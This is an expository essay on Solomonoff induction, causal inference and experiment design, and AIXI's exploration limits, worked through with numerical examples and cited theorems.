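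Arbital's dialogue applies this to a baby. Ashley guesses that a baby's brain starts with about 75 megabytes of innate wiring. A program of that size can beat Solomonoff induction by at most 75 megabytes, or 600 million bits, over its whole life. Blaine infers that after one second of webcam video, about four billion bits, the forecaster will predict the vast majority of pixels at least as well as the baby. That may be so, but the theorem limits only the baby's total advantage. If part of the baby's wiring concerns snakes, the forecaster may not lose those bits until a snake appears.

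### Why the theorem needs no experiments

The source μ is the whole process that delivers the bits, including anyone who decides what to record. If an editor selects the footage, the theorem applies to the editor, the camera and the world together. The program that describes all three may be longer, which would raise the limit, but the forecaster does not have to select anything. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the requirement as enough observations from a computable source, with no condition on who chose them.

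The theorem also counts only errors about things that happen. Its average weights each forecast by the probability of the history that leads to it, so a forecast for a history that never occurs has no weight. In the barometer example, if nobody ever touches the needle, no reading can show whether the low pressure or the falling needle brings the rain. If the program for the pressure hypothesis is three bits shorter, the odds start at 8 to 1 in its favour and never change. The forecaster never finds out which hypothesis is right, but this does not increase its total error.

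If somebody occasionally pushes the needle, the theorem covers those occasions too, but the forecaster may take a very long time to become accurate about them. Suppose the source has a 1,000-bit program and the chance of a push is one in a million each day. The forecaster can expect to be wrong by 0.9 or more about the rain after a push at most 428 times, since 428 × 0.81 is about 347. At that rate, 428 pushes would take more than a million years. An experimenter who pushed the needle once a day would make that many pushes in 14 months.

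The log loss result settles part of a contest that one participant proposed in 2011 between Solomonoff induction and the whole scientific community. If a program can simulate how the scientists forecast, their lead over Solomonoff induction in total log loss is at most the length of that program. Blaine often says that the mixture contains an exact copy of the mathematician Terence Tao. In this sense it does, but the copy can only forecast the bits it receives and cannot change which bits those are. Once real scientists run an experiment, they receive a different stream, and the theorem does not compare forecasts made on different streams.

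### Computability and the choice of machine

The assumption that the source is computable is weak, but it is still an assumption about the world. Sterkenburg thinks this assumption is hard to evaluate, and mentions a joke by the statistician Mark Schervish that nature, as far as he knows, does not have the same computational limits as statisticians. The result about log loss does not need the assumption, because it compares Solomonoff induction with computable forecasters on any stream. It shows only that Solomonoff induction does nearly as well as any method a computer could run.

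The limit of 347 also depends on the reference machine, because K does. If translating programs for another machine takes 10,000 extra bits, the limit for the same source could rise to about 3,800. Critics object that forecasts depend on the machine too. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) explains the defenders' reply, which is that forecasters with different machines almost surely come to agree as data accumulate. That is true, but it does not help anyone who has seen only a few bits.

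The method's uncomputability is a harder problem. Blaine compares Solomonoff to Claude Shannon, who in 1950 described how a computer with unlimited power could play perfect chess. When LessWrong republished the dialogue as Yudkowsky (2021), *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*, a reader objected that Shannon's method needs huge but finite computation, while Solomonoff's needs infinite computation.

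The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already found an argument, published in 1963, that no cleverer program can close this gap. For any forecaster that a computer can run, we can construct a stream by computing its forecast at each step and then choosing the bit it considers less likely. A computer can produce this stream, since it can run the forecaster. The forecaster never gives the actual bit more than 50%, so its squared error is at least 1/4 at every step. The total passes 347 within about 1,400 steps and grows without limit.

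Neth uses Putnam's argument to show that two standard defences of Solomonoff induction conflict. Defenders answer the objection about the choice of machine by saying that the different versions converge, and the objection about computability by saying that real systems can approximate the ideal. But a usable approximation is itself computable, so by Putnam's argument it gives probability zero to some computable stream. Two approximations may rule out different streams, so they may not converge. They may even move towards complete disagreement as they receive the same data. One could accept only approximations that rule out the same streams, but that would mean assuming more about the world than that it is computable, which Solomonoff induction was meant to avoid.

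A defender might answer that an agent's real probabilities are those of the ideal forecaster and that the approximations are just tools for calculating them. Neth doubts that any physical system could have uncomputable probabilities. Sterkenburg adds that every computable forecaster counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction given a suitable choice of machine, so the advice to approximate it gives a designer very little guidance.

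I find no good answer to this dilemma in the defenders' favour, if they want practical guidance.

Running experiments would not let them avoid this failure, however. An experimenter's rules for choosing tests and drawing conclusions must also be computable if anyone is to follow them, so a computable environment could simulate those rules and make each forecast wrong in the same way.

### The record of someone who acts

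Many interesting data streams are records of somebody's actions. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Blaine proposes giving the forecaster everything Ashley has ever seen and heard and having it predict what she will see next. Ashley suspects that the problem may be unsolvable for a learner that cannot pick its own questions. Blaine replies that Ashley picked the questions intelligently, and suggests imagining an entire advanced civilisation studying the record for years, rather than one person. Such a civilisation would hardly give up because Ashley had chosen where to look.

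The convergence theorem supports him on this point. If a program could calculate the probabilities for Ashley and her surroundings together, the theorem would apply to her record like any other. Her 75 megabytes of wiring would add about 208 million to the limit on total squared error. She estimates that her visual system passes on about a megabit per second, or 86 billion bits a day. If we ignore the information needed to describe her surroundings, the average squared error over the first day would be at most 0.0024, even though the forecaster cannot choose its data.

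### Adding her motor commands

Ashley also asks whether the forecaster should see her brain's outputs as well as its inputs. She says it mattered to her own development that the room shifted when she told her eyes to move. Blaine agrees that the outputs would make prediction easier, but thinks a forecaster could probably find patterns in the inputs without them.

Suppose Ashley keeps glancing left or right at random, equally often, and the wall on her left is white and the one on her right is black. A forecaster that sees only the pictures can do no better than give white a 50% probability each time, but one that also sees the command for each glance before the picture soon predicts the colour almost perfectly.

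The convergence theorem does not measure this difference. Without the commands, the true probability of a white picture is 50%, so a forecaster that gives 50% has zero squared error against that probability. Its log loss is still one bit per glance. The forecaster with the commands avoids that loss only if it takes them as given, as in Sunehag and Hutter's form for agents, which assigns probabilities to perceptions given actions. If it must also predict the commands, it loses the same bit on the command instead of the picture.

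In ordinary life, the pictures soon reveal most of what Ashley did. For example, the whole scene shifts when she turns her head. The commands help most when her action and an outside event would look the same. If everything goes dark, she may have closed her eyes or the power may have failed. A forecaster with her commands can tell which happened at once, while one without them has to wait for more evidence.

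Including the commands raises a technical worry, because the theorem then requires Ashley's choices to come from a computable source too. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) studied a simple version of this problem in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*. In their example, every even bit repeats the odd bit before it, but the odd bits can be anything. They proved that Solomonoff induction with rescaled weights eventually learns to predict the even bits, and that it eventually learns any computable rule of this kind that is always right when it applies. Without rescaling, the method fails on some of these streams. If Ashley's commands are the odd bits and their effects are the even bits, the forecaster can learn the effects however she makes her choices. But the result sets no limit on how long this takes, and it does not cover effects that involve chance.

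### Questions she never asked

Blaine limits his claim to facts that the data reflect. Suppose Ashley walks past a locked cellar every day and never opens it. Two equally short programs agree on everything she sees, but in one the cellar contains a piano and in the other it is empty. The forecaster will give both programs the same probability as long as she keeps walking past, and no amount of thought by an advanced civilisation will change that. If she opens the door one day, the forecaster loses only about one bit. Its ignorance barely affects its forecasting performance, but would matter to someone who wanted the piano.

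The same gap exists for actions. If Ashley never pulls a certain lever, her motor commands contain no example of pulling it. The forecaster can still generalise from other levers, but the convergence theorem does not guarantee that its forecast for this one is any good. An agent deciding whether to pull the lever would need that forecast.

Even the questions Ashley does ask are well chosen mainly for her, because she looks where she expects to learn something given what she already knows. A forecaster with unlimited computing power may have already worked out the answer from earlier data, yet still be undecided between two hypotheses that have never occurred to her. An observation that distinguished those hypotheses would help the forecaster most, but she has no particular reason to make it. Blaine concedes that the forecaster might learn even faster if it controlled the eye itself, but he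 does not estimate how much faster.

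## Proofs about what choosing the data adds

A forecaster that chose its own data would learn some things faster. It could also answer some questions about cause and effect that unchosen data can't settle, because the competing answers fit every possible record of such data equally well.

### Three explanations of one record

Suppose a record lists pairs of readings, X and Y. Each reading is 1 half the time and 0 half the time, and the two agree in 90% of pairs. X might cause Y, with a fair coin setting X and Y copying X 90% of the time. Y might cause X in the same way. Or a hidden fair coin might cause both, with X and Y each independently copying it about 94.7% of the time. All three explanations give the same probability to every list of pairs, so a million more pairs would not change their relative weights.

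The explanations predict different results when somebody sets X to 1 from outside. If X causes Y, Y will be 1 with probability 0.9. If Y causes X, or if a hidden coin drives both, setting X has no effect on Y, which will be 1 with probability 0.5. Suppose an experimenter sets X to 1 ten times and Y comes out as 1 nine times. Any particular sequence of results with nine 1s has probability 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or 0.0387, if X causes Y, and 0.5¹⁰, or 0.00098, on either rival explanation. The ten trials therefore favour "X causes Y" by about 40 to 1 over each rival. To distinguish "Y causes X" from the hidden coin, the experimenter has to set Y.

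The order of events can help a little. If X always happens before Y, then Y cannot cause X, but a hidden cause of both remains possible. For example, a fall in air pressure causes the barometer's drop and the storm.

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl gives the example of a shop that wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price. The shop cannot work this out from its sales data alone, because customers will react to the new price. Even if the price was sometimes high in the past, that may have been at Christmas, when people were keen to buy anyway.

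### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that the problem with X and Y is general. They represent the world as a structural causal model, which is a list of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from its direct causes and from chance factors outside the model. An intervention replaces one variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged.

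We can use such a model to answer questions on three levels, which they call seeing, doing and imagining. In seeing, we ask how probable Y is given that we observed X to be 1. In doing, we ask how probable Y would be if we set X to 1. In imagining, we start from what really happened and ask what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a patient who took a drug and died would have lived without it.

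The causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost every model, the answers on one level do not determine the answers on the level above. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing, because for any model we can construct a second that gives the same probabilities to everything an observer might see but different results under some intervention. If the variables depend on one another, a single hidden factor determines them all in the second model, as the hidden coin did.

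Where they are independent, the rival model contains an influence that can't be detected from the record. In one of the paper's examples, half the patients receive a treatment, half recover, and treatment and recovery are uncorrelated. This record fits a useless treatment, but it also fits a model in which treating everybody would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

Bareinboim and colleagues note that more data and computing power do not change this result, so it applies fully to Solomonoff induction. The result does not depend on chance either. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) treats deterministic models that share one history but differ under intervention as a small case of the same theorem.

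*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) examines how much a record can leave out. One of its constructions is like a box with a master switch, ten relays and ten lamps. A lamp lights only if the master switch and all the relays wired to it are on. Left alone, the relays follow the master switch, so an observer sees everything on half the time and everything off the other half. A very short program describes this record, but 2¹⁰⁰ different boxes produce it, because each of the 100 possible wires between relays and lamps may be present or absent.

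If all the wirings are equally probable, an observer guessing the wiring has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of being right, however long the record is. An experimenter can hold one relay off, wait for the master switch to come on, and see which lamps stay dark. Ten such settings reveal all 100 wires, and Emadi proves that fewer are not enough in the worst case. The number of bits the observer lacks grows with the square of the number of variables.

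The theorem also implies that experiments generally can't determine what would have happened to someone under a different treatment. Bareinboim and colleagues describe two models in which a randomised trial would find that a treatment has no effect on the survival rate. In one, patients who took the treatment and died would have died anyway. In the other, they would have lived without it, and the treatment saves as many people as it kills. No experiment can distinguish the two models, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient at the same time.

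### How many experiments are enough

The relays needed one setting each, but an experimenter who can set many variables at once often needs far fewer experiments. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, ask how many experiments it takes to find all the causal links among N variables. Their experimenter randomises variables, setting their values by lottery so that their usual causes no longer affect them. If she can randomise only one variable at a time, N − 1 experiments are always enough, and in the worst case she needs all of them. If she can randomise any number together, the worst case falls to log₂(N) + 1 when N is a power of two, including one experiment in which she only observes.

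| Variables she can randomise at once | Experiments needed for 64 variables, worst case |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63 |
| up to 8 | 19 |
| any number | 7 |

The logarithm comes from numbering the variables in binary and running one experiment for each digit. Eight variables, for example, can be numbered from 000 to 111, which gives three experiments. The first randomises the variables whose first digit is 1, the second those whose second digit is 1, and the third those whose third digit is 1. The numbers of any two variables differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises one of the pair and not the other. If the randomised variable directly causes the other, the two stay associated whatever else we take into account. If they do not stay associated, either the other variable directly causes the randomised one or there is no direct link, and passive observation shows which.

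An "experiment" in this count means choosing which variables to randomise and then running enough trials to learn exactly which variables are independent of which. Eberhardt and colleagues also assume that there are no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no bias in which cases enter the sample. The first assumption would have ruled out the hidden coin without any experiment on X. They conjecture that with hidden causes N single-variable experiments are always enough, or 2 log₂(N) if the experimenter can randomise many variables together. Both formulas give two experiments for X and Y, the number the example requires.

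### What a forecaster can get from other people's interventions

As with the barometer, not knowing the cause doesn't make the forecaster's predictions any worse while nobody intervenes. If somebody does intervene, the results may enter the record. A forecaster that reads the notes on the ten trials will move to odds of 40 to 1, as the experimenter did, provided the notes show which values of X she set. Okasha's chemist likewise had to know that she had added the impurities herself. Suppose instead that the notes omit this and that the experimenter set X at random in one pair out of ten. If a hidden coin drives both readings, the overall rate of agreement falls from 90% to 86%. A forecaster could easily mistake this drop for a slightly weaker connection between X and Y and never suspect an experiment.

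Even a record full of actions may not be a record of experiments. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, patients who took a drug had a survival rate 43 percentage points higher than those who did not. Yet if doctors gave the drug to everybody, only 25% would survive, against 40% if they gave it to nobody. Each treatment is a deliberate act, but the doctors are good at choosing the patients who benefit, so their reasons for acting are connected with who will survive.

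In this case the record can still yield the right answer, because it includes the symptom that guided the doctors. If we know that nothing else relevant guided them, we can compare treated and untreated patients with the same symptom status, then average the results over all patients. That knowledge must come from outside the record. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, state the general rule that conclusions about interventions require assumptions beyond those needed for associations. The causal hierarchy theorem is compatible with this, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general proof that causal inference is impossible.

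### What assumptions can add to observation

Under fairly mild assumptions, the direction of an influence can sometimes be inferred from a record of observations. Suppose a lawn is wet after rain or after the sprinkler has run, and the sprinkler runs on a timer that ignores the weather. In the record, a wet lawn is associated with both rain and the sprinkler, but rain and the sprinkler are independent of each other. If the wet lawn caused both, they would normally be associated. The record therefore suggests that the influence runs towards the lawn.

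"Normally" here means under an assumption that researchers call faithfulness, which is that every independence in the record comes from the causal structure and not from influences that happen to cancel. The treatment that looks useless but would raise recovery to 75% violates this assumption. Emadi shows that the record determines the results of all interventions if there are no hidden common causes, every combination of values sometimes occurs, and we already know which variables directly influence which. If we don't know the structure but can assume faithfulness, the number of missing bits grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables instead of its square. The box of relays and lamps fails these conditions because the only combinations that ever occur are all on and all off.

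Faithfulness does not help with only two variables, because neither direction implies any independence. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, propose to use program length here, the same quantity that fixes the weights in Solomonoff induction. Their theory covers single objects, such as texts or genomes, each written as a string of bits. The algorithmic Markov condition says that the shortest description of all the objects together is as long as the sum of the shortest descriptions of each one given its direct causes:

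$$K(x_1,\dots,x_n) \;=\; \sum_{j=1}^{n} K\big(x_j \mid pa_j^{*}\big)$$

Here K is the length of the shortest program, pa*ⱼ is the shortest program that prints the direct causes of xⱼ, and the equation holds up to a constant.

It follows that if two objects have a lot of information in common, either one influenced the other or something else influenced both. Suppose two people each write down the same 1,000 bits. They seem to have conferred, unless the bits are the number π in binary. A short program prints those bits, so the two strings have little information in common in this sense, and they could plausibly match by coincidence.

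The condition detects a connection but not its direction. Marx and Vreeken (2021), in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*, explain that information is symmetric, meaning that describing x and then y with the help of x takes as many bits, up to a constant, as describing y and then x with the help of y. For example, if two essays share a page, describing them together saves the same number of bits whichever writer copied it.

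To get the direction of causation, Janzing and Schölkopf add a second postulate. The process that produces the cause should be independent of the mechanism that turns cause into effect, so the shortest description of the whole consists of a separate description of each. Marx and Vreeken illustrate this with the altitudes and temperatures of cities. Lifting a city into the air would cool it by the same mechanism that makes other high cities cold, but turning on every heater in the city would not raise its altitude.

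Janzing and Schölkopf work through a case in which X takes two values equally often and Y is a measurement. Y follows the same bell curve for both values of X, but shifted along the scale for one of them, so the overall distribution of Y has two humps. If X causes Y, we need three numbers to describe the case: the midpoint between the humps, the distance between them and their width. If Y causes X, we need the same three numbers to describe Y, plus two more for the S-shaped curve that shows how the probability of each value of X depends on Y. At 20 bits per number, the description takes 60 bits if X causes Y and 100 bits if Y causes X.

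Y → X is possible, but it requires a strange coincidence, because the position and slope of the S-curve have to match the humps exactly. If somebody built a machine that read Y and set X by its own S-curve, the result would almost never be two neat bell curves.

Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs doesn't guarantee that it finds the true direction by itself. A program can store the three numbers once, calculate both the two-humped curve and the matching S-curve from them, and then draw Y before X. This program is longer than its rival only by the few lines that do the calculation, however many bits the numbers take. The 40-bit difference appears only if we require separate descriptions of cause and mechanism, which is an assumption about the world that the universal prior does not contain. Marx and Vreeken warn that the difference between the directions can also vanish in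 practical methods unless one encodes the model independently of the data.

The postulate also fails to favour either direction in some cases. In the original example of X and Y, both directions consist of a fair coin and a 90% copying rule, so their descriptions are equally long. The descriptions are also equally long when the effect is a linear function of a normally distributed cause plus normally distributed noise. Marx and Vreeken also assume no hidden common cause. Since no program can compute K, working methods replace it with cruder measures of complexity, and *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* (2023) cautions that the theory does not necessarily guarantee that these methods return the correct direction.

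### Finding a boundary in ten looks

For many other questions, unchosen data would eventually give the answer, and choosing the data only saves time, though it can save a great deal. Suppose a road one kilometre long changes from gravel to tarmac at an unknown point, and we want to locate that point to within a metre. If we can choose where to look, we start in the middle. If we find gravel there, the change lies further on, so we look next in the middle of the remaining half. Ten looks narrow the range to 1/1024 of a kilometre, just under a metre.

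Suppose we receive photographs from random points and take the earliest point that shows tarmac as our estimate. The estimate is within a metre only if some photograph comes from the first metre of tarmac. Each photograph has a one in a thousand chance, so the probability that n photographs all miss is 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5% at about 3,000 photographs, so choosing where to look cuts the number of observations by a factor of 300.

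A forecaster that receives the random photographs still predicts well, though. If it learns where each photograph comes from, then forecasts the surface, and initially considers every position for the change equally probable, its expected log loss over all 3,000 photographs is about 11 bits. The loss over ten well-chosen looks is 10 bits, since gravel and tarmac are equally probable each time. The random photographs therefore contain about as much information in total, but most of them contain almost none. The first provides 0.72 bits on average and the 3,000th about 0.0005 bits. The forecaster makes few mistakes while it waits for an informative photograph, but the delay is a problem for anyone who needs to find the boundary soon.

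The advantage of choosing depends on the structure of the problem. If the whole road is gravel apart from one metre of tarmac, each look at gravel rules out only that metre, so the search can't be halved. Somebody who chooses where to look may need about 1,000 looks, one for every metre, compared with the same 3,000 random photographs for 95% confidence. Similarly, finding the 20-bit code of a combination lock takes about half a million attempts on average if the codes are tried in any order without repeats, and about a million if they are tried at random with repeats allowed.

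### Saving data and saving computation

Queries are also known to save computing time. One example is learning a finite automaton, a simple machine that has a fixed number of internal states, reads a string of symbols and then answers yes or no. An automaton with two states can check whether a string contains an even number of 1s. The learner has to work out the machine's internal structure from its answers.

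The computer scientist Dana Angluin found an efficient way to do this with queries in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987). The learner may ask whether the machine accepts a particular string. It may also propose a complete automaton, and a teacher either confirms it or supplies a string on which it is wrong. The learner keeps a table of string beginnings and endings. If two beginnings followed by the same ending get different answers, they must have left the machine in different states. Each counterexample reveals at least one state the learner had missed, so the learner makes at most 99 wrong proposals for a machine with 100 states. The running time is polynomial in the number of states and the length of the counterexamples.

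The task looks much harder when the learner cannot choose the strings. E. Mark Gold proved in *Complexity of Automaton Identification from Given Data* (1978) that finding the smallest automaton that fits a given set of examples is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve thousands of other problems that nobody can solve quickly. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant went further in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, first presented in 1989. They showed that a fast method for learning from random examples to predict an automaton's answers, even slightly better than chance, would break widely used forms of encryption.

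These results matter a great deal to real learners but not to Solomonoff induction, because an ideal forecaster can check every automaton. There are at most about 2¹⁴²⁹ automata with 100 states that read bits. One that is wrong about more than 1% of random strings has less than a 99% chance of matching each random example. After about 100,000 examples, there is a 95% chance that all such automata have been ruled out, in which case any remaining automaton will be right about at least 99% of further random strings. The ideal forecaster can therefore learn enough from random examples, and queries only help slower learners avoid a search they could not finish.

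The hardness results are therefore weak evidence against a pure forecaster as an ideal. Queries help for different reasons in the road and relay examples, although people sometimes cite the power of queries as if it were all of one kind. In the road example, a learner with unlimited computing power still needs thousands of random photographs, and in the relay example even an infinite record would not be enough.

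Queries do not always save computation either. In *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (1995), Angluin and Michael Kharitonov showed that for several richer classes of machines and formulas, no fast method can learn to predict the answers, even if the learner may ask about any string. The result rests on standard assumptions about encryption.

### Ranking experiments without running them

Somebody who can choose an experiment needs a way to compare the options. The statistician Dennis Lindley supplied one in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956). He measured uncertainty by entropy, the standard measure in bits of how spread out a set of probabilities is, and valued an experiment by how much it should reduce that uncertainty on average:

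$$\text{gain}(e) \;=\; H(\theta) \;-\; \sum_{y} P(y \mid e)\, H(\theta \mid y, e)$$

Here θ stands for the hypotheses, H for the entropy of their probabilities, e for the experiment and y for its possible results.

For X and Y, suppose the three explanations start out equally probable, which gives an uncertainty of 1.585 bits. If we set X to 1, Y will be 1 with probability 0.633, and the uncertainty will then be 1.524 bits. Otherwise it will be 1.349 bits. The average is 1.460, so the expected gain is 0.125 bits. The same calculation works for other options and at later stages:

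| Next step | At the start | If Y was 1 in nine of ten trials | If Y was 1 in five of ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch another pair | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set X to 1 | 0.125 bits | 0.033 bits | 0.002 bits |
| Set Y to 1 | 0.125 bits | 0.012 bits | 0.147 bits |

At the start, setting X and setting Y are equally useful. If nine of the ten trials that set X gave Y = 1, more of those trials are still the best way to become sure. If only five did, "X causes Y" is almost ruled out, and setting Y is about 90 times as useful as setting X because it can distinguish between the other two hypotheses.

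One can do all of this before touching either variable. Brössel and Huber (2014), in *Bayesian Confirmation*, make the same point with a different measure. They multiply the difference each possible result would make to a hypothesis by the probability of that result, then add up the products. They argue more broadly that philosophers have defined confirmation in a way that rules out this use. They leave open which measure of difference is best, and the one they try awkwardly gives negative value to results that count against the hypothesis. For "X causes Y" at the start, setting X to 1 scores −0.06, which is lower than the score of 0 for watching another useless pair. Lindley's measure avoids this problem because it counts a drop in uncertainty as a gain whichever hypothesis benefits.

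A pure forecaster can supply every number the calculation needs, provided that its data include descriptions of experiments. Even if nobody ever intervenes on X, one can add "the experimenter sets X to 1" to the forecaster's history, read off the probability of each result, then add each result in turn and see how the forecasts change. The forecaster can therefore rank experiments that it has no means of performing, as long as it takes the setting as given and not as evidence about what the experimenter believed when she chose it.

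The ranking is only as accurate as the forecasts behind it, and the convergence theorem does not cover forecasts for histories that never occur. If the universal prior gives "X causes Y" a probability of one in a million, the expected gain from setting X will be tiny, and a user who follows the ranking may never run the one test that would have corrected the mistake. The number of bits gained also does not measure importance. A page of an old telephone directory contains thousands of bits that we do not know, so reading it would rank above almost any physics experiment unless somebody first restricts θ to questions that matter.

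### What free evidence is worth

I. J. Good, whose crows appeared earlier, connected evidence with decisions in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). He proved that someone who maximises expected value never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before she decides, and expects to do better if some possible result would change her decision. If U(a | y) is the expected value of act a after result y, the theorem is

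$$\max_a \sum_y P(y)\,U(a \mid y) \;\le\; \sum_y P(y)\,\max_a U(a \mid y)$$

On the left-hand side, she must choose one act for all possible results, while on the right she can choose the best act for each result. The right-hand side cannot be smaller, because she could always ignore the result and do what she would have done without it.

For example, suppose that a player wins £100 if Y is 1, and can pay £25 beforehand to have X set to 1. The three explanations are equally probable. If she pays, she wins with probability 0.633 and expects £38.33 after the fee. If she doesn't, she expects £50, so she is better off not paying. If she could first run ten free trials with X set to 1, it would be worth paying only if Y came out as 1 at least eight times. The option to run these trials would raise her expectation to about £53.74. Knowing the true explanation for certain would raise it to £55.

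A single free trial is worth nothing to the player. Even if Y came out as 1, the probability that X causes Y would rise only to 47%, and she needs 62.5% before paying makes sense. The trial still has an expected information gain of 0.125 bits on Lindley's measure. Experiments can therefore rank differently by information gain than by practical value, because only practical value depends on what the player stands to win.

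Good's theorem assumes that gathering the evidence uses no resources, that the agent will update on it correctly, and that looking does not change the situation. The last assumption fails for a card player whose opponents know that he has seen their cards, and he may do worse than if he had never looked.

The theorem also applies to forecasting if we treat each forecast as an act and log loss as the penalty. Suppose that tomorrow somebody will set X to 1, and the forecaster must give a probability for Y. Its expected loss is 0.948 bits today, but would be 0.931 bits if it could see the result of one trial first. A forecaster can therefore have a reason to want an experiment, which is to predict a particular future event more accurately. This does not determine how much reward an agent should give up to explore for a given reduction in log loss.

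The reason to run experiments disappears if the aim is to forecast whatever comes next. A forecaster that could choose its own data and wanted only a low total loss would do best to choose data that are easy to predict, such as the view from a camera pointed at a blank wall. Accuracy can favour an experiment only after someone has decided which event matters.

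## Proofs about ideal agents that act

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's reward-seeking version of Solomonoff induction, receives a numerical reward with every observation, so it does not have to decide which events matter. Mathematicians have proved that its forecasts of what actually happens to it become accurate, much as Solomonoff induction's do, but that its actions can stay bad for ever.

### AIXI's formula

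AIXI and its environment take turns. At step k the agent outputs an action aₖ and receives a percept xₖ, which contains an observation and a reward rₖ. For an agent that lives for m steps, Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines the next action in effect as

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{x_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{x_m}\big(r_k+\cdots+r_m\big)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=x_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

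The formula is easier to read from right to left. The last sum runs over programs q, which are the agent's hypotheses. Each program reads actions and prints percepts, so one program might print a reward of 1 whenever the agent presses the left button and 0 whenever it presses the right. The sum includes only programs that reproduce the history so far and the possible future under consideration. As in Solomonoff induction, a program's weight halves with each extra bit of length. The hypotheses differ from those in Solomonoff induction only in that they take actions as inputs.

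The bracket adds up the rewards from the present step to the last one. The maxima and sums to its left alternate because the agent will see the result of each action before it chooses the next. Each sum averages over what might happen, and the maximum inside it selects the best next action for each possibility. If the agent had to fix all its actions in advance, it could never benefit from an experiment, because it could not act on the result.

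AIXI's formula has no separate term for curiosity. AIXI explores only when it expects the information to increase later reward by more than the reward it gives up now. Its reason to explore therefore comes from its goal of maximising reward, and its forecasts determine how strong that reason is.

Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He claimed that passive problems, such as predicting a sequence or classifying objects, can be reduced to induction, but active problems cannot. His examples of active problems are playing games and searching for the lowest value of an unknown function, such as the cost of a production process. A system that always proposes the process it currently expects to be cheapest fails at this search, because each proposal also determines what it learns next.

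An agent can accurately forecast the data it receives and still make poor forecasts about actions it has not tried, as with the lever that Ashley never pulled. So the claim can hold even though AIXI consists of a forecaster and a search through possible plans.

### Why no similar error bound holds for actions

The convergence theorem for Solomonoff induction, which limits the total squared error of its predictions, also applies to AIXI's forecasts. Hutter notes that the proof is the same and that the actions play no active part in it. The theorem covers on-policy predictions, which are forecasts of what follows if the agent goes on acting as it does. To choose well, an agent also needs off-policy predictions, which are forecasts of what would follow if it acted differently. Hutter showed that the agent's choices converge to the best ones when its off-policy errors stay within a fixed multiple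 of its on-policy errors and it looks only a limited distance ahead. He conceded that some relevant environments do not meet the condition on errors.

He also gave an example with two buttons and two possible environments, in which no agent can do well in both environments. In one, an agent that presses the left button first gets a reward of 1 at every later step, whatever it does, and an agent that presses the right button first gets 0 for ever. In the other, the buttons are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in will get 0 for ever in one of them, whichever button it chooses. If it tosses a coin, it loses half the possible reward on average.

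Suppose a 20-bit program describes each environment and the agent lives for a million steps. Solomonoff's limit on a forecaster's total squared error is then about 7, but an agent can lose a million units of reward through its first action. If it lived twice as long, it could lose twice as much, so no limit on the agent's loss can depend only on the length of the program.

Hutter shows the same problem in an example with no irreversible choice. One action out of a very large number always gives a reward of 1, and all the others give 0. As with the combination lock, an agent may need about a million attempts to find a 20-bit code. Its possible losses grow as 2 to the power of the program's length, while the limit on a forecaster's losses grows only in proportion to that length.

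Hutter suggested that a fairer measure would count pressing the wrong first button as one bad decision rather than a million lost rewards. Each decision would be judged from the position the agent had reached, and an agent would be doing well if its rate of bad decisions fell to zero. He expected AIXI to meet this standard in every practically relevant environment. The standard needed revision, however, and AIXI fails the version that other researchers later adopted.

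### An option the agent has never tried

Suppose an agent can choose between two levers at every step. It knows that lever A always gives a reward of 0.5. It has never tried lever B, which either always gives 1 or always gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward counts for 0.9 times as much if it comes one step later.

Pulling A for ever is worth 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 and so on, which comes to 5. If B pays 1, pulling it for ever is worth 10. If B pays 0, the agent loses one step's reward and returns to A, which leaves it with 0.9 × 5, or 4.5. If p is the probability that the agent gives to "B always pays 1", trying B is worthwhile when

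$$10p + 4.5(1-p) > 5$$

This is true when p is above 1/11, so AIXI will explore by trying a lever even if it assigns only a 10% chance to the lever being any good. If it could not switch back, p would have to be above 1/2.

If p is below 1/11, however, the agent pulls A forever. Pulling A gives it no information about B, so p never changes. Every on-policy forecast is correct, because the agent expects 0.5 and receives 0.5. If B would have paid 1, the agent earns half of what it could have at every step, and nothing it observes reveals this.

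A small difference in program length can cause this outcome. If the program in which B gives a reward of 1 is three bits longer than the alternative, the odds against it are 8 to 1 and the agent tries B. If it is four bits longer, the odds are 16 to 1 and the agent never tries B. A more patient agent will try B at longer odds, but there is always a limit.

| Discount factor | Probability above which the agent tries B | Extra bits at which it never tries B |
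|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1/11 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 1/101 | 7 |
| 0.999 | 1/1001 | 10 |

A pure forecaster with the same prior would learn B's reward by watching somebody else pull it once. If the reward was 1, the forecaster would lose about four bits on that observation and forecast correctly from then on. AIXI would learn just as quickly from seeing the other person's trial, if its hypotheses assigned B the same reward whoever pulled it. AIXI's difficulty is therefore getting the data rather than drawing the right conclusion from them.

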